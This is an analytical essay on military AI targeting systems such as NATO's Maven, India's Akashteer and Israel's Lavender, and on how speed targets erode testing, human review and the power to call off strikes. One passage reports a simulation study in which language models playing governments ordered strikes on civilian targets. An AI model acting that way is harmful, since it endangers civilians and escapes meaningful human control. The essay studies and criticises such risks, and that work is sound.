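NATO saved time by buying an existing product without a competition. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* quotes a SHAPE representative as saying that Maven was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations". That is a reasonable argument for buying it, but without competing bids NATO had less chance to compare Maven's errors with another product's. Without the text of the requirement, outsiders also can't check whether officials wrote it around Maven's existing features.

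Going by the dates, the rhetoric could have influenced SHAPE's requirement. In July 2024 NATO revised its AI strategy and called it "vital" to use new AI technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". SHAPE must have outlined its requirement around September. But American commands were already using Maven heavily, which would have been reason enough for SHAPE to want it.

### Testing Maven

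In 2021, before NATO bought Maven, the alliance and its members committed to six principles for military AI, which included rules on testing. Under the reliability principle, every application must have well-defined uses, and its developers and users must test it for those uses throughout its life. The governability principle, like the American principle of the same name, covers the ability to switch off a misbehaving system. NATO also promised appropriate risk or impact assessments before deployment.

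Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) described the revised strategy as "much more detailed and directive" about testing than the original. NATO planned an alliance-wide system of test centres and a "baseline recommendation of best practices". A recommendation may help testers decide what to measure, but it doesn't bind suppliers.

NATO did much of its own testing of Maven after the purchase. NCIA expected staff to start using the software within 30 days of its announcement on 14 April 2025. An official told Rozouvan that NATO would demonstrate Maven at an interoperability exercise that spring but, for technical reasons, would not officially test it alongside other systems. In August, according to the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), NATO's training centre in Norway, David was still looking forward to the exercise Steadfast Duel as his command's "first real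 test" of the technology.

This order was less risky than it would have been for a new product because several members had already used Maven in operations. But software that works with one army's data may fail with another's. David told Defence iQ that an AI model trained on one system's terminology can't integrate data from another without a shared structure, which Maven has to supply. NATO therefore needed to test Maven with its own data.

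Maven reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026 and met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). In November, Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* still described the milestone as initial operating capability. The requirements may include time limits or error rates, but the Centre's announcement gives neither. The only test result it describes is that Maven automated the scripting of an exercise and the opposing force's responses. This helps a training centre, but it is little evidence that the software identifies the right targets.

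NATO's security board also cleared Maven for use on classified networks. Such clearance shows that software protects secrets but doesn't establish whether its suggestions are correct. David expects the clearance to let his team connect more systems without having to "go through accreditation hurdles over and over again". This would save time with little downside if someone still tested how each new connection affected Maven's output.

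The need for such tests is growing because soldiers build applications in Maven themselves. They had made about 50 by June 2026, and David expected hundreds of people to be building software by the end of the year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. If his team of eight had to check all 50 applications, each person would be responsible for about six, and every update would add to the work. Vice Admiral Morley, a senior NATO officer, sounded more cautious about the software. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," he told Janes, which reported that he wanted AI to improve decisions under clear constraints.

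### Who decides in Maven?

David told Defence iQ that the AI "doesn't make the decision" and that a human must stay in the loop for lethal attacks. In AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, his head of AI, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, described a smaller role for people. Lubecke said that machines have to exchange data directly and that "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough control to change the course of a fight that is going badly.

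The two officers may not disagree. Lubecke was explaining how to pass data between machines quickly, and a person doesn't need to approve every message between a radar and a map. But he was also talking about a move towards "autonomous warfare", where it matters a great deal when a human "has to" be involved. NATO's principles require clear human responsibility and "appropriate human-machine interaction", but they don't specify which decisions a person must approve.

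Maven can also enforce some checks without slowing anyone down. For example, a member state might share a commercial satellite image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. In the past, a staff officer had to remember the condition. Lubecke said a tag in the image's data can now keep the image out of the targeting process, "so you can't even make the mistake anymore". NATO could write such a rule into a requirement and test it by trying to break it.

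Allies can use the same software but apply different checks. Kreps reports that NATO officials at a base in Sicily acknowledged that members apply different confidence thresholds and operating rules to their AI systems. Suppose software gives an 85 percent confidence score that a vehicle is a rocket launcher. A country with a threshold of 80 percent might attack at once, while one with a threshold of 90 percent would wait for a person to review the image. Kreps recommends common thresholds and a record of the model version and evidence behind each recommendation. If the allies adopted the lower threshold to avoid delay, though, the stricter country would lose its human review in cases like this one.

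### Twenty-four months to adopt a product

In June 2025, three months after the Maven purchase, NATO's leaders endorsed the *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) to adopt new technology faster. "We are in what we call a tech race," NATO official Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe told Euronews (2025). Under the plan, members should generally take no more than 24 months from identifying a need to acquiring a product and integrating it into their forces. They should generally spend three months on market research and finish testing and integration within 12 months of finding a possible solution.

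These measurable targets apply to adopting equipment, not to making decisions in battle, and they aren't binding. The plan uses "in general" and "should" throughout, lets the timeline vary with the product, and leaves implementation to the members, which develop nearly all of the alliance's capabilities. NATO (2026) restated the 24-month commitment in its July 2026 summit package. Members also agreed to link trials to contracting routes chosen in advance, so they could quickly buy products that passed their tests.

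The plan treats testing as part of adoption. Leaders accepted more "acquisition and procedural risks", but also agreed to pilot permanent test ranges and award badges to products that had gone through trials. Twelve months is generous compared with the delivery times in many Chinese requests or the 30 days the United States prefers for new AI models. A badge would be most useful to buyers if it recorded the error rate and test conditions as well as the product's maturity.

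By the plan's measure, Maven took about 21 months, from when SHAPE outlined its requirement to when Maven reached full technical capability. That is within the 24-month limit, although the purchase came before the plan. NATO officials usually quote six months, which covers only the time up to the acquisition and leaves out most of the testing and integration.

### Halving the time to a decision

NATO has also set a numerical target for faster decisions. Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future methods of fighting, is working on Next Generation Targeting, a project to connect members' systems through AI. The command's *Next Generation Targeting Helps NATO Move Faster from Information to Decision* (2026) gives the project's goal as a cut of "more than 50 percent in time to decision". In an overview of the project, the command calls the delay between information and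 decision the "greatest vulnerability" on a battlefield full of drones and missiles. Meeting the goal would let allied forces work "deep inside an opponent's decision cycle", which is Boyd's idea in almost his own words.

Neither document gives a baseline time or an error limit. Suppose a staff now spends 45 minutes collecting and merging reports and 15 checking the target, for a total of 60. Software that cut the collecting and merging to 14 minutes would bring the total to 29 without shortening the check. The staff could also reach 29 minutes by cutting the collecting and merging to 24 and the check to five. Both would meet the time goal, but the second would cut the time for checking by two-thirds.

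The command also expects the software to reduce 10,000 potential targets to a prioritised list of 1,000. If officers spent five minutes on each of the 1,000, the review would take them about 83 hours of work, or more than eight hours for a team of ten. Officers might never look at the other 9,000. If the software wrongly discarded 1 percent of those, commanders would miss 90 targets they wanted to see.

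According to the overview, the system can "shrink staff sizes" and let the remaining staff follow and validate more targets. If half as many people validated twice as many targets in the same time, each target would get a quarter of the attention. This could be acceptable if the software reliably handled the routine checks. The command plans to give the software the rules of engagement and legal thresholds. Software can easily apply a rule that forbids attacks within 500 metres of a hospital, if its map is right, but judging whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive is much harder.

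The command promises "meaningful human control" and calls human judgment "the ultimate authority", but sets no minimum time for that judgment. It scheduled trials for June, September and October 2026. Trials like these could provide the missing baseline if staff timed collecting and checking separately and counted mistakes at each step.

### India's Akashteer

India's clearest official praise of speed is for Akashteer, an air defence network that merges data from army and air force radars and helps units on the ground decide what to shoot at. *Akashteer*, a publication by the government's Press Information Bureau, claims that the network "sees, decides, and strikes faster than anything the world has fielded". The government says that it intercepted every incoming projectile when Pakistan attacked on the night of 9 May 2025, but that would not show that it is the fastest in the world. The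 government gives no response times for Akashteer or its foreign rivals.

Akashteer saves time partly by replacing manual data entry. An aircraft can cover 18 kilometres in a minute, as Aviation & Defence Universe's *Akashteer Transforming India's Air Defence with Cutting Edge Technology* points out. If an operator needed 20 seconds to type in a radar contact, the aircraft would be six kilometres closer by the time the contact appeared on the screen.

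The Army also lets front-line units decide for themselves whether to engage hostile aircraft, which may remove a second opinion from headquarters. But every unit sees the same picture of the sky, which the government says lowers the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft. With a good picture, even an inexperienced crew may make better decisions than a distant general whose information is out of date.

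Kreps writes that India deployed Akashteer in 2024 "before procedures were fully codified", which brought a short-term advantage but meant that doctrine lagged behind. The date fits The Week's *Akashteer, India's automated air defence control and reporting system, redefines modern warfare* (2025), which reported in May that the Army had inducted the system about a year earlier. Kreps doesn't specify which procedures were missing, though the lack of instructions on who may fire, and when, would matter far more than the lack of a maintenance manual.

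The Indian government's account mentions no procedures, testing or rule on human approval, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim. The Army did validate the system in simulated scenarios of future war. When Aviation & Defence Universe reported the validation, the Army had received 107 of the 455 systems it needed. The validation may have been an extra check on a product that had passed earlier tests. The Army expected another 105 systems by March 2025 and the other 243 by March 2027, so it could still correct faults and complete its procedures before most of the systems arrived.

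### India's framework for trustworthy AI

India has its own framework for evaluating military AI, called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, which rests on five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, and the head of the state defence research organisation launched it on 17 October 2024, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal. By then the Army had probably been using Akashteer for several months.

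In *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Gowri (2025) writes that the framework provides structured criteria for judging a system throughout its development. But India's governance of military AI, Gowri finds, lacks explicit, enforceable rules and relies on the organisations' own practices, with no legal penalties. An officer could therefore use the framework to reject an unreliable tool, but a programme that didn't follow it might face no consequences.

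India later told the United Nations that it "is developing" the framework, although it had already launched it. It may have meant that it was still working on the details. The same document, India's *UNSG Submission*, calls human judgement and oversight "essential" to reduce risks and comply with the laws of war, but it doesn't require a commander to approve each attack. Gowri, who works at an air-power think tank, proposes that armed forces begin with people closely involved and move towards full automation as they gain confidence in a system.

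The language of decision advantage has also spread in India. Dhruvas (2026), in a paper for the military think tank CENJOWS, writes that "decision superiority" has replaced "information dominance" as the main objective. The paper defines decision superiority by both the quality and the speed of choices made under uncertainty. In February 2026 the Indian Army released decision-support applications of its own, according to a headline in DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2026).

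India is also trying to buy equipment faster. News On AIR's *DAP 2026 has been designed to bolster self-reliance, accelerate acquisition timelines* (2026) reported that the defence ministry designed a draft procurement procedure partly to "accelerate acquisition timelines". For urgent purchases, the draft favours equipment that is already in service or proven abroad, and emphasises "minimising trials", according to Pant and K. The draft covers all kinds of equipment, so general procurement reform explains it better than theories about fast decisions do. It could still reduce the testing of AI, which is less likely than a rifle to work in a new country. For example, software that recognises vehicles in a European forest may do badly in the Himalayas.

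### France, Ukraine and Australia

The French Army has developed a command system called Arcadia with companies including Mistral AI, Thales and Airbus. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, called it "our response to Maven" (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*). But Justel argued for Arcadia on the grounds of digital sovereignty and data exchange with allies, not faster decisions. He said that Arcadia was designed to meet NATO's Federated Mission Networking standards and that Maven had not integrated them. Palantir replied that Maven complied with the principles of those standards and that it was working towards certification.

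The French Army had already tried Arcadia in exercises in Romania and France before taking it to a NATO exercise in June 2026. A networking standard is easier to test than "faster decisions" because testers can check whether two systems exchange a message correctly, although this doesn't establish whether the message is true.

Ukraine has the strongest reason to hurry, and its developers added data fusion and automated target recognition to the Delta battlefield system during the war. Soldiers had also used Telegram, a messaging app, to coordinate. But in September 2024 the government banned it on state-issued devices, despite its speed and convenience, because Russian forces could use it to track movements and spread malicious messages.

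A Microsoft-supported article in The Strategist argued that Australia and its partners can't outbuild China, so they need an advantage in precision, speed and coordination. It also called for field tests, practice in recovering from compromised AI, and ultimate human authority. The article is a contribution to a debate rather than official policy, so it doesn't show what the Australian government requires.

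### The plans compared

| State or alliance | Stated aim | Measurable time target | Testing rule | Rule on human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO: Maven | "Accelerated decision-making" | Not found in public documents | Principles call for testing throughout the system's life | Not found in public documents; principles require human responsibility |
| NATO: Next Generation Targeting | Outpace the opponent's decisions | More than 50% less time to decide, from an unstated baseline | Same principles; trials planned for 2026 | Human judgment is the "ultimate authority"; no procedure given |
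| NATO: Rapid Adoption Action Plan | Win the "technology adoption race" | Adoption generally within 24 months | Testing and integration generally within 12 months | Not found in public documents |
| India: Akashteer | Decide and strike faster than any other system | Not found in public documents | Five general principles; no binding rule found | Not found in public documents; UN submission calls human judgement "essential" |
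| France: Arcadia | An alternative to Maven | None in Ruitenberg's report | Trials in exercises; designed to NATO networking standards | None in Ruitenberg's report |
| Ukraine: Delta | Combine battlefield data and update software quickly | None in Kreps's account | None in Kreps's account | None in Kreps's account |

Ruitenberg and Kreps weren't compiling procurement rules, so France and Ukraine may have rules that the two writers don't mention. The gaps for NATO and India are stronger evidence that no such rules exist, because both published a good deal about the systems. Even so, armed forces often keep performance limits secret so that an enemy can't plan around them.

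Akashteer and Maven suggest that talk of speed does not reliably produce binding speed requirements. Officials praised both systems for speeding up decisions, but no public requirement sets a time for either. Next Generation Targeting comes closer because it has a number for speed, but only as a project goal.

### Why the plans differ

Threats explain part of the difference. India built Akashteer to defend against aircraft and missiles, whose flight time limits how long it has to respond, so it would probably have wanted a fast network whatever its officials called the aim. NATO describes a similar threat from drones and missiles, but its headquarters also plan operations that last for weeks, where the deadline is much less clear.

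NATO's adoption plan is softly worded because thirty-two governments had to accept it, and each keeps control of its own purchases. NATO can be stricter about software for its own headquarters, but even there it needs members to share their data. A government that worries about how its images will be used has a reason to insist on checks such as Lubecke's tags.

Dependence on American software affects which qualities officials emphasise. France wants a system it can control, so its general talked about sovereignty. David answers these concerns by saying that NATO owns its data and controls all software updates. If so, NATO can refuse an update until someone has tested it. The White House did not order American agencies to secure that safeguard until June 2026. India's government presents Akashteer as fully home-grown, but Gowri notes that India runs open-source language models on Western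 cloud services, and wants India to build its own.

These documents show little influence from parliaments or courts. Gowri complains that India has no law with penalties for breaking its AI rules. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir's products within two years, according to AFCEA, which linked the demand to Europe's wider debate about digital sovereignty. A national parliament can press its own government in this way, but NATO has no legislature that could order it to publish Maven's error rate.

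## What happens to human review and the power to stop?

Human review of a target is meant to catch mistakes while someone can still prevent the attack. The law of war similarly requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The law sets no minimum time for either duty, so a speed requirement can keep a reviewer in the process but remove most of the time the review needs. A 2026 experiment found that American cadets resisted bad advice from AI better than civilians of the same age did, but it did not isolate the effect of having less time.

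### What a reviewer is for

Suppose software marks a building as a command post because of heavy radio traffic. A reviewer needs to find out whether the traffic comes from that building, whether the enemy is still using it, who else is inside or nearby, and whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive. The reviewer can't learn any of this from the software's confidence score, which is based on the same radio traffic. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as a recent image, and time to examine it.

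Reviewers also face the faults that testers miss. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that formal methods and simulations can assess AI systems only partially. The number of faults also varies between models. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises for *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), with three language models acting as the governments involved. All three ordered strikes on civilian targets, but LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Newer models have replaced both, so the figures are a poor guide to current software. The fourfold difference still matters for an army that changes models every few months, because the checking that was enough for the old model may be too little for the new one.

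### The duties to verify and to suspend

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main duties. In the text published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and must not launch an attack if they expect the harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Even after deciding to attack, they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

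The treaty also requires attackers who are in doubt to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house or school is not in military use. It gives no percentage, so a programme office can't look up whether a confidence score of 85 percent leaves too much doubt. Britain declared that the rule on persons applies only when "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reproduces the declaration in its database of laws.

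Much depends on the word "feasible". Britain understands it to mean practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. If a missile will hit a ship in 60 seconds, a check that takes five minutes isn't feasible. The question is harder when the attacking army has set the deadline itself. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. A government might reply that the pace of its operations is one of the circumstances to be taken into account. But Article 57 also covers the choice of methods, and adopting a process that allows 30 seconds per building is arguably such a choice.

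Better software may also make the duty stricter. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from West Point's centre for the law of war, observes that the meaning of "feasible" has changed with new ways of gathering and combining information. If a program can find yesterday's drone footage of a building in five seconds, an officer can hardly argue that reviewing the footage was impractical.

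According to a United Nations list from July 2024, the treaty binds Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Israel have joined only Protocol III, which concerns a protective emblem. India, Iran, Pakistan and Türkiye are not on the list. NATO members therefore use the same targeting software under different treaty obligations.

States outside the treaty may still have similar duties under customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as binding. The American Branch of the International Law Association (2020) noted that earlier US administrations had concluded that many of the Protocol's rules reflect customary law, or principles that American forces consistently follow. A 2023 passage in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, quoted by Lawfare, requires targeting decisions to be consistent with "the obligation to take feasible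 precautions to verify" the target. According to the Department of Defense, the same revision recognised a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. An earlier edition had denied that customary law included this presumption. The Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive a Pentagon procedure for checking targets, but not the legal duty behind it.

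### What calling off an attack requires

To stop an attack when the situation changes, someone has to notice the change, understand what it means, reach a person with the authority to call off the attack, and send an order that the crew or weapon can still obey. Suppose a drone shows a bus pulling up beside an ammunition store 70 seconds before a missile will hit the store. The analyst takes 20 seconds to be sure it is a bus and 25 to reach the officer in charge. The officer decides in 10 seconds, and the order takes 5 to arrive. The missile gets the order after 60 seconds and can still turn away if it has that ability. If the analyst's message waits in a queue for another 15 seconds, the order arrives too late. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, so the order to stop must reach the crew before they fire.

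Cutting the time between approval and firing makes the officer less likely to get another look at the target before the strike. If a drone passes over the target every ten minutes, cutting the interval from ten minutes to one reduces the chance of another look from 100 percent to 10 percent. But the situation also has less time to change, so the officer is less likely to need to stop the strike.

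Britain holds that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack extends only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. This is reasonable, since a gunner can't recall a shell. But it is awkward for procurement, because if a supplier builds no way to abort an attack, the operator cannot stop it and so, on the British reading, has no duty to. The commanders who chose the system would still have their planning duties, but those would not help civilians once the attack was under way.

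### How a speed requirement weakens review

A requirement can reduce review without mentioning it, by increasing the number of cases. If *N* review teams are on duty around the clock and *C* cases arrive each day, the average time for each case is

*t* = 86,400 × *N* / *C* seconds,

because a day has 86,400 seconds. With 20 teams, 1,000 cases a day leave 28.8 minutes for each, and 5,000 leave under six. To restore the 28.8 minutes, the army would need 100 teams. Keeping 20 teams on duty at all hours already takes about 60 teams in eight-hour shifts. The average also hides busy periods. If half of the 1,000 cases arrive within four hours, those 500 get 9.6 minutes each.

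Faster software raises *C* but does not change *N*, which usually depends on another office's staffing plan. The officials who write the software requirement may therefore never see the effect on review.

Sorting cases by difficulty can recover much of the lost time. If 4,000 of the 5,000 cases are easy enough to check in one minute, the 20 teams have nearly 25 minutes for each of the other 1,000. This works only if someone can tell which cases are easy. If the software does the sorting and misidentifies a school with high confidence, a team will spend only one minute checking that case.

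A time limit on the whole process, from detection to decision, cuts the time for review more directly. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, considers whether people can learn to decide faster. Armed forces can point to fighter pilots, who practise until they respond quickly and precisely. Devitt accepts that training can speed up rehearsed, intuitive choices to some extent, but says it cannot do the same for slow, reflective reasoning. The distinction between the two kinds of thinking is controversial, as Devitt acknowledges, but it fits the difference between recognising a familiar tank and judging whether an attack would cause excessive harm.

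Devitt proposes that commanders do the slow thinking in advance. They would study an autonomous system in simulations, slowed down where necessary, and then write an "advance control directive" about what it may do. Devitt models this on the document in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. The directive suits missile defence, but it can't replace the power to suspend an attack, which exists to deal with facts that appear only after the planning is over. The Pentagon's idea of pre-approved, "event-driven" authorities has the same limit.

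Review also weakens when acceptance becomes the default. Suppose software sends a target to a gun crew unless an officer objects within 30 seconds. An officer who is busy with another case approves the attack by doing nothing. If the weapon then fires without further human input, it would count as autonomous under Directive 3000.09 even though the officer could have overridden it. A less obvious default arises when approval takes one click and rejection takes two minutes of typing. A reviewer with under six minutes per case then loses about a third of that time by rejecting a target. Wood and colleagues list action bias, the tendency to prefer acting over holding back, among the concerns about decision-support software. A design like this would add to that bias.

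The software may also not pause for human review. A written procedure can require an officer to check every target, but the check can't stop anything if the program has already passed the target to the next step. Developers are unlikely to add a pause unless the requirement calls for one, because any wait slows the process. Hegseth's memorandum requires seven projects to report operational cycle time, and a programme that reports it may have to count every minute an officer spends thinking as delay.

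### What experiments have found

Researchers studied automation bias long before current AI systems. They distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate tool may therefore make its users worse at catching the mistakes that remain, even though there are fewer of them.

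*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public group comes from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults and includes only respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants identified aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of their wings and the shape of their wing tips and tails. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave a first answer, usually received advice that the researchers said came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

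The main comparison used the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Result in easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Did not switch on correct advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

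The 3.9 percent seems low partly because the 516 trials include those in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model limited to wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets had about a one in twelve chance of following it. They interpret the second row as evidence of aversion to algorithms, but that is uncertain because the number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The row therefore probably includes many rounds in which the first answer already agreed with the AI and there was no reason to change it.

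The cadets had an advantage in this experiment, but its cause is uncertain. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 percent, little better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained when the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. The researchers think West Point's training may explain it but did not test this.

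The cadets also changed their answers more often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they were told it was still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but it makes reviewers depend on honest test reports. If an office shortens the tests and still describes the software as extensively tested, careful officers will trust it too much.

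The experiment does not show what happens when a speed requirement cuts the time for review. The time limits varied together with how much of the aircraft participants could see, and Kahn and colleagues do not report results for each limit. To isolate time pressure, researchers would have to show everyone the same pictures and advice, and randomly assign some people 10 seconds and others two minutes.

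The cadets also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Officers using Britain's Asgard see the software's proposal first, which could make it harder to form an independent view, so officers using such a system may do worse than the cadets did. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice a target or a danger that the software did not flag.

Reviewers can also trust software too little. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system aboard the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. An army therefore can't fix excessive trust by telling officers to distrust the machine. Kahn and colleagues warn equally against procedures that require staff to trust AI more than its accuracy justifies, because the commanders who wrote the procedure, rather than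 a biased operator, are then responsible for the mistake.

### Does speed free time for judgment?

Supporters of decision-support software argue that it can improve review. Drinkall summarises their case as faster decisions, a clearer view of the situation and less mental strain on decision-makers. Kathleen Hicks, whom Drinkall quotes, said that AI could "improve the quality and accuracy of those decisions" as well as speed them up. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) reports that proponents also expect more accurate operations and better compliance with the law of war.

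The argument is plausible at each step. An analyst who spends 40 minutes copying coordinates between systems isn't using judgment during that time, and is tired when it is needed. Software can do the copying, find a second image, and check the target against a list of hospitals. The officer then has more evidence, fresher information and more time to think. Slow review can also do harm, if soldiers come under fire from a launcher that their own side found an hour earlier.

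But the argument assumes that the army spends the saved time on judgment. Suppose 20 teams work around the clock and need 60 minutes per case, 40 for gathering information and 20 for checking it. Software cuts the gathering to 4 minutes. The army can use the saving in several ways:

| Choice | Teams on duty | Cases a day | Minutes of checking per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 20 | 480 | 20 |
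| Check more carefully | 20 | 480 | 56 |
| Handle more targets | 20 | 1,200 | 20 |
| Reduce the staff | 8 | 480 | 20 |
| Demand 2,880 cases a day | 20 | 2,880 | 6 |

Only the second row matches the supporters' promise in full. When more targets are handled, the check on each target stays the same, but the number of mistakes still rises. If one case in a hundred is mistakenly approved, 480 cases a day will produce about five mistakes and 1,200 will produce 12. A commander might accept that if the extra strikes would end the fighting sooner, but would then be arguing for more strikes instead of better judgment.

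A requirement can reveal which row of the table its writers had in mind. A limit on the time software takes to gather information is compatible with every row. A target for cases per day, or for the time from detection to decision, encourages shorter checks unless the requirement also protects time for them. The public evidence favours the lower rows. The XVIII Airborne Corps measured its gain from Maven by the staff it no longer needed, and NATO's overview of Next Generation Targeting said smaller staffs would validate more targets. Neither mentioned more time per target, though orders that outsiders can't see may still reserve it.

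### Approval without review

An officer can approve every strike without reviewing any of them. The officer may have full legal authority but only ten seconds to decide, no evidence apart from the software's summary, or a superior who asks for an explanation only after a refusal. The record will still show that a human approved the attack. The Canadian think tank CIGI warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that judgment may become "increasingly procedural" when people come to associate success with the speed and scale of targeting.

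Approval rates are a poor way to detect inadequate review. Suppose the software is wrong in 2 percent of cases. A careful officer who catches four-fifths of the errors and rejects nothing else approves 98.4 percent of cases. An officer who approves everything lets through five times as many errors, but has an approval rate only 1.6 percentage points higher.

An army could tell the two officers apart by planting known errors among the real cases, with a safeguard to prevent anyone from acting on the planted errors. The careful officer would catch about 80 percent of them and the other officer none. The army could also check the software's logs for how long each case was open and whether the reviewer looked at the original images. A long time on screen is weak evidence of careful review, since the officer may have been doing something else, but four seconds is too short for anyone to examine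 three images.

Comparing rejection rates in busy and quiet hours would provide further evidence. If officers reject 6 percent of cases on a quiet night and 1 percent of similar cases during a rush, the workload is probably affecting some of their decisions. The power to stop needs its own test, in which someone raises an alarm at an unannounced moment during an exercise and an observer times how long the attack takes to halt. An officer who passes the planted-error test may still fail this one if the order to stop has to go through a headquarters that isn't answering.

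## What happened when faster targeting was used in Gaza and Iran?

Israeli forces in Gaza and American forces in Iran used software to find targets faster than analysts could by hand, and both struck far more targets a day than in earlier campaigns. The evidence that officers spent less time checking each target comes mostly from anonymous officials. It is still uncertain to what extent shorter checks contributed to particular mistakes, including the missile strike that killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

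### Israel's production of targets

In 2023, Aviv Kochavi, who had commanded the Israeli military until that January, told the news site Ynet that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 11-day war of May 2021, he said, a new machine produced 100 in a day, and Israel attacked half of them. In *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book, an officer writing as Brigadier General Y.S. argued that people were a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Journalists later identified him as the commander of Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. An army that sees approval as a bottleneck has a reason to shorten the step in which an officer can reject a target.

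Both men described their methods before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. By its own count, the Israeli military struck about 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days of the war that followed, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war, it struck between 5,000 and 6,000 targets in 51 days, or about 110 a day.

The military has publicly described one of the systems it used, the Gospel, which mainly recommends buildings as targets. In November 2023, it said on its website that the Gospel used AI to produce recommendations quickly, and that the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. A high match rate is good evidence of accuracy if the analyst identifies the target before seeing the recommendation, but if the analyst sees the recommendation first, automation bias could produce the same rate.

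### Lavender and the 20-second check

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender, a system that rates people instead of buildings, comes from anonymous sources. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. They told him that Lavender estimated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said the army began to rely on Lavender widely after staff checked a few hundred of its results by hand and found about 90 percent correct.

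One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes per name.

The officers also said Lavender could confuse militants with police officers, civil defence workers or relatives, or with someone using a phone that a militant had once owned. Checking the target's sex would catch the mistake if a sister now had the phone, but not if a brother did.

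If Lavender was wrong about one in ten of the 37,000 people it marked, it wrongly marked 3,700. This is the number of people marked, not the number Israel attacked, and the error rate comes from a small, unpublished sample. Six officers who broadly agree are better evidence than one, though they may have known each other or shared a view of the war.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, in a reply that The Guardian published in April 2024. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people forces could attack. It also said its orders required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the law allowed an attack.

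The two accounts conflict over what Lavender does, but not necessarily over how long the checks took. The military cited a duty to examine each target but didn't say how long that took, and an officer could formally meet that duty in 20 seconds. A log of how long each file stayed open would help settle the question, but the military hasn't released one.

### Permissive rules in Gaza

Israel also changed its rules on civilian harm, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the software. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 allowed mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. Abraham's sources gave a similar limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a strike on a junior militant. They also said that the army often attacked such men at home, using another system that reported when they had arrived.

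Under these rules, a strike could kill a correctly identified fighter and 20 of his neighbours, so the number of civilian deaths doesn't measure how often Lavender or its users picked the wrong person. The rules could also raise the tempo of strikes without any new software, because an army allowed to attack junior militants in their homes has many more targets than one that attacks only commanders.

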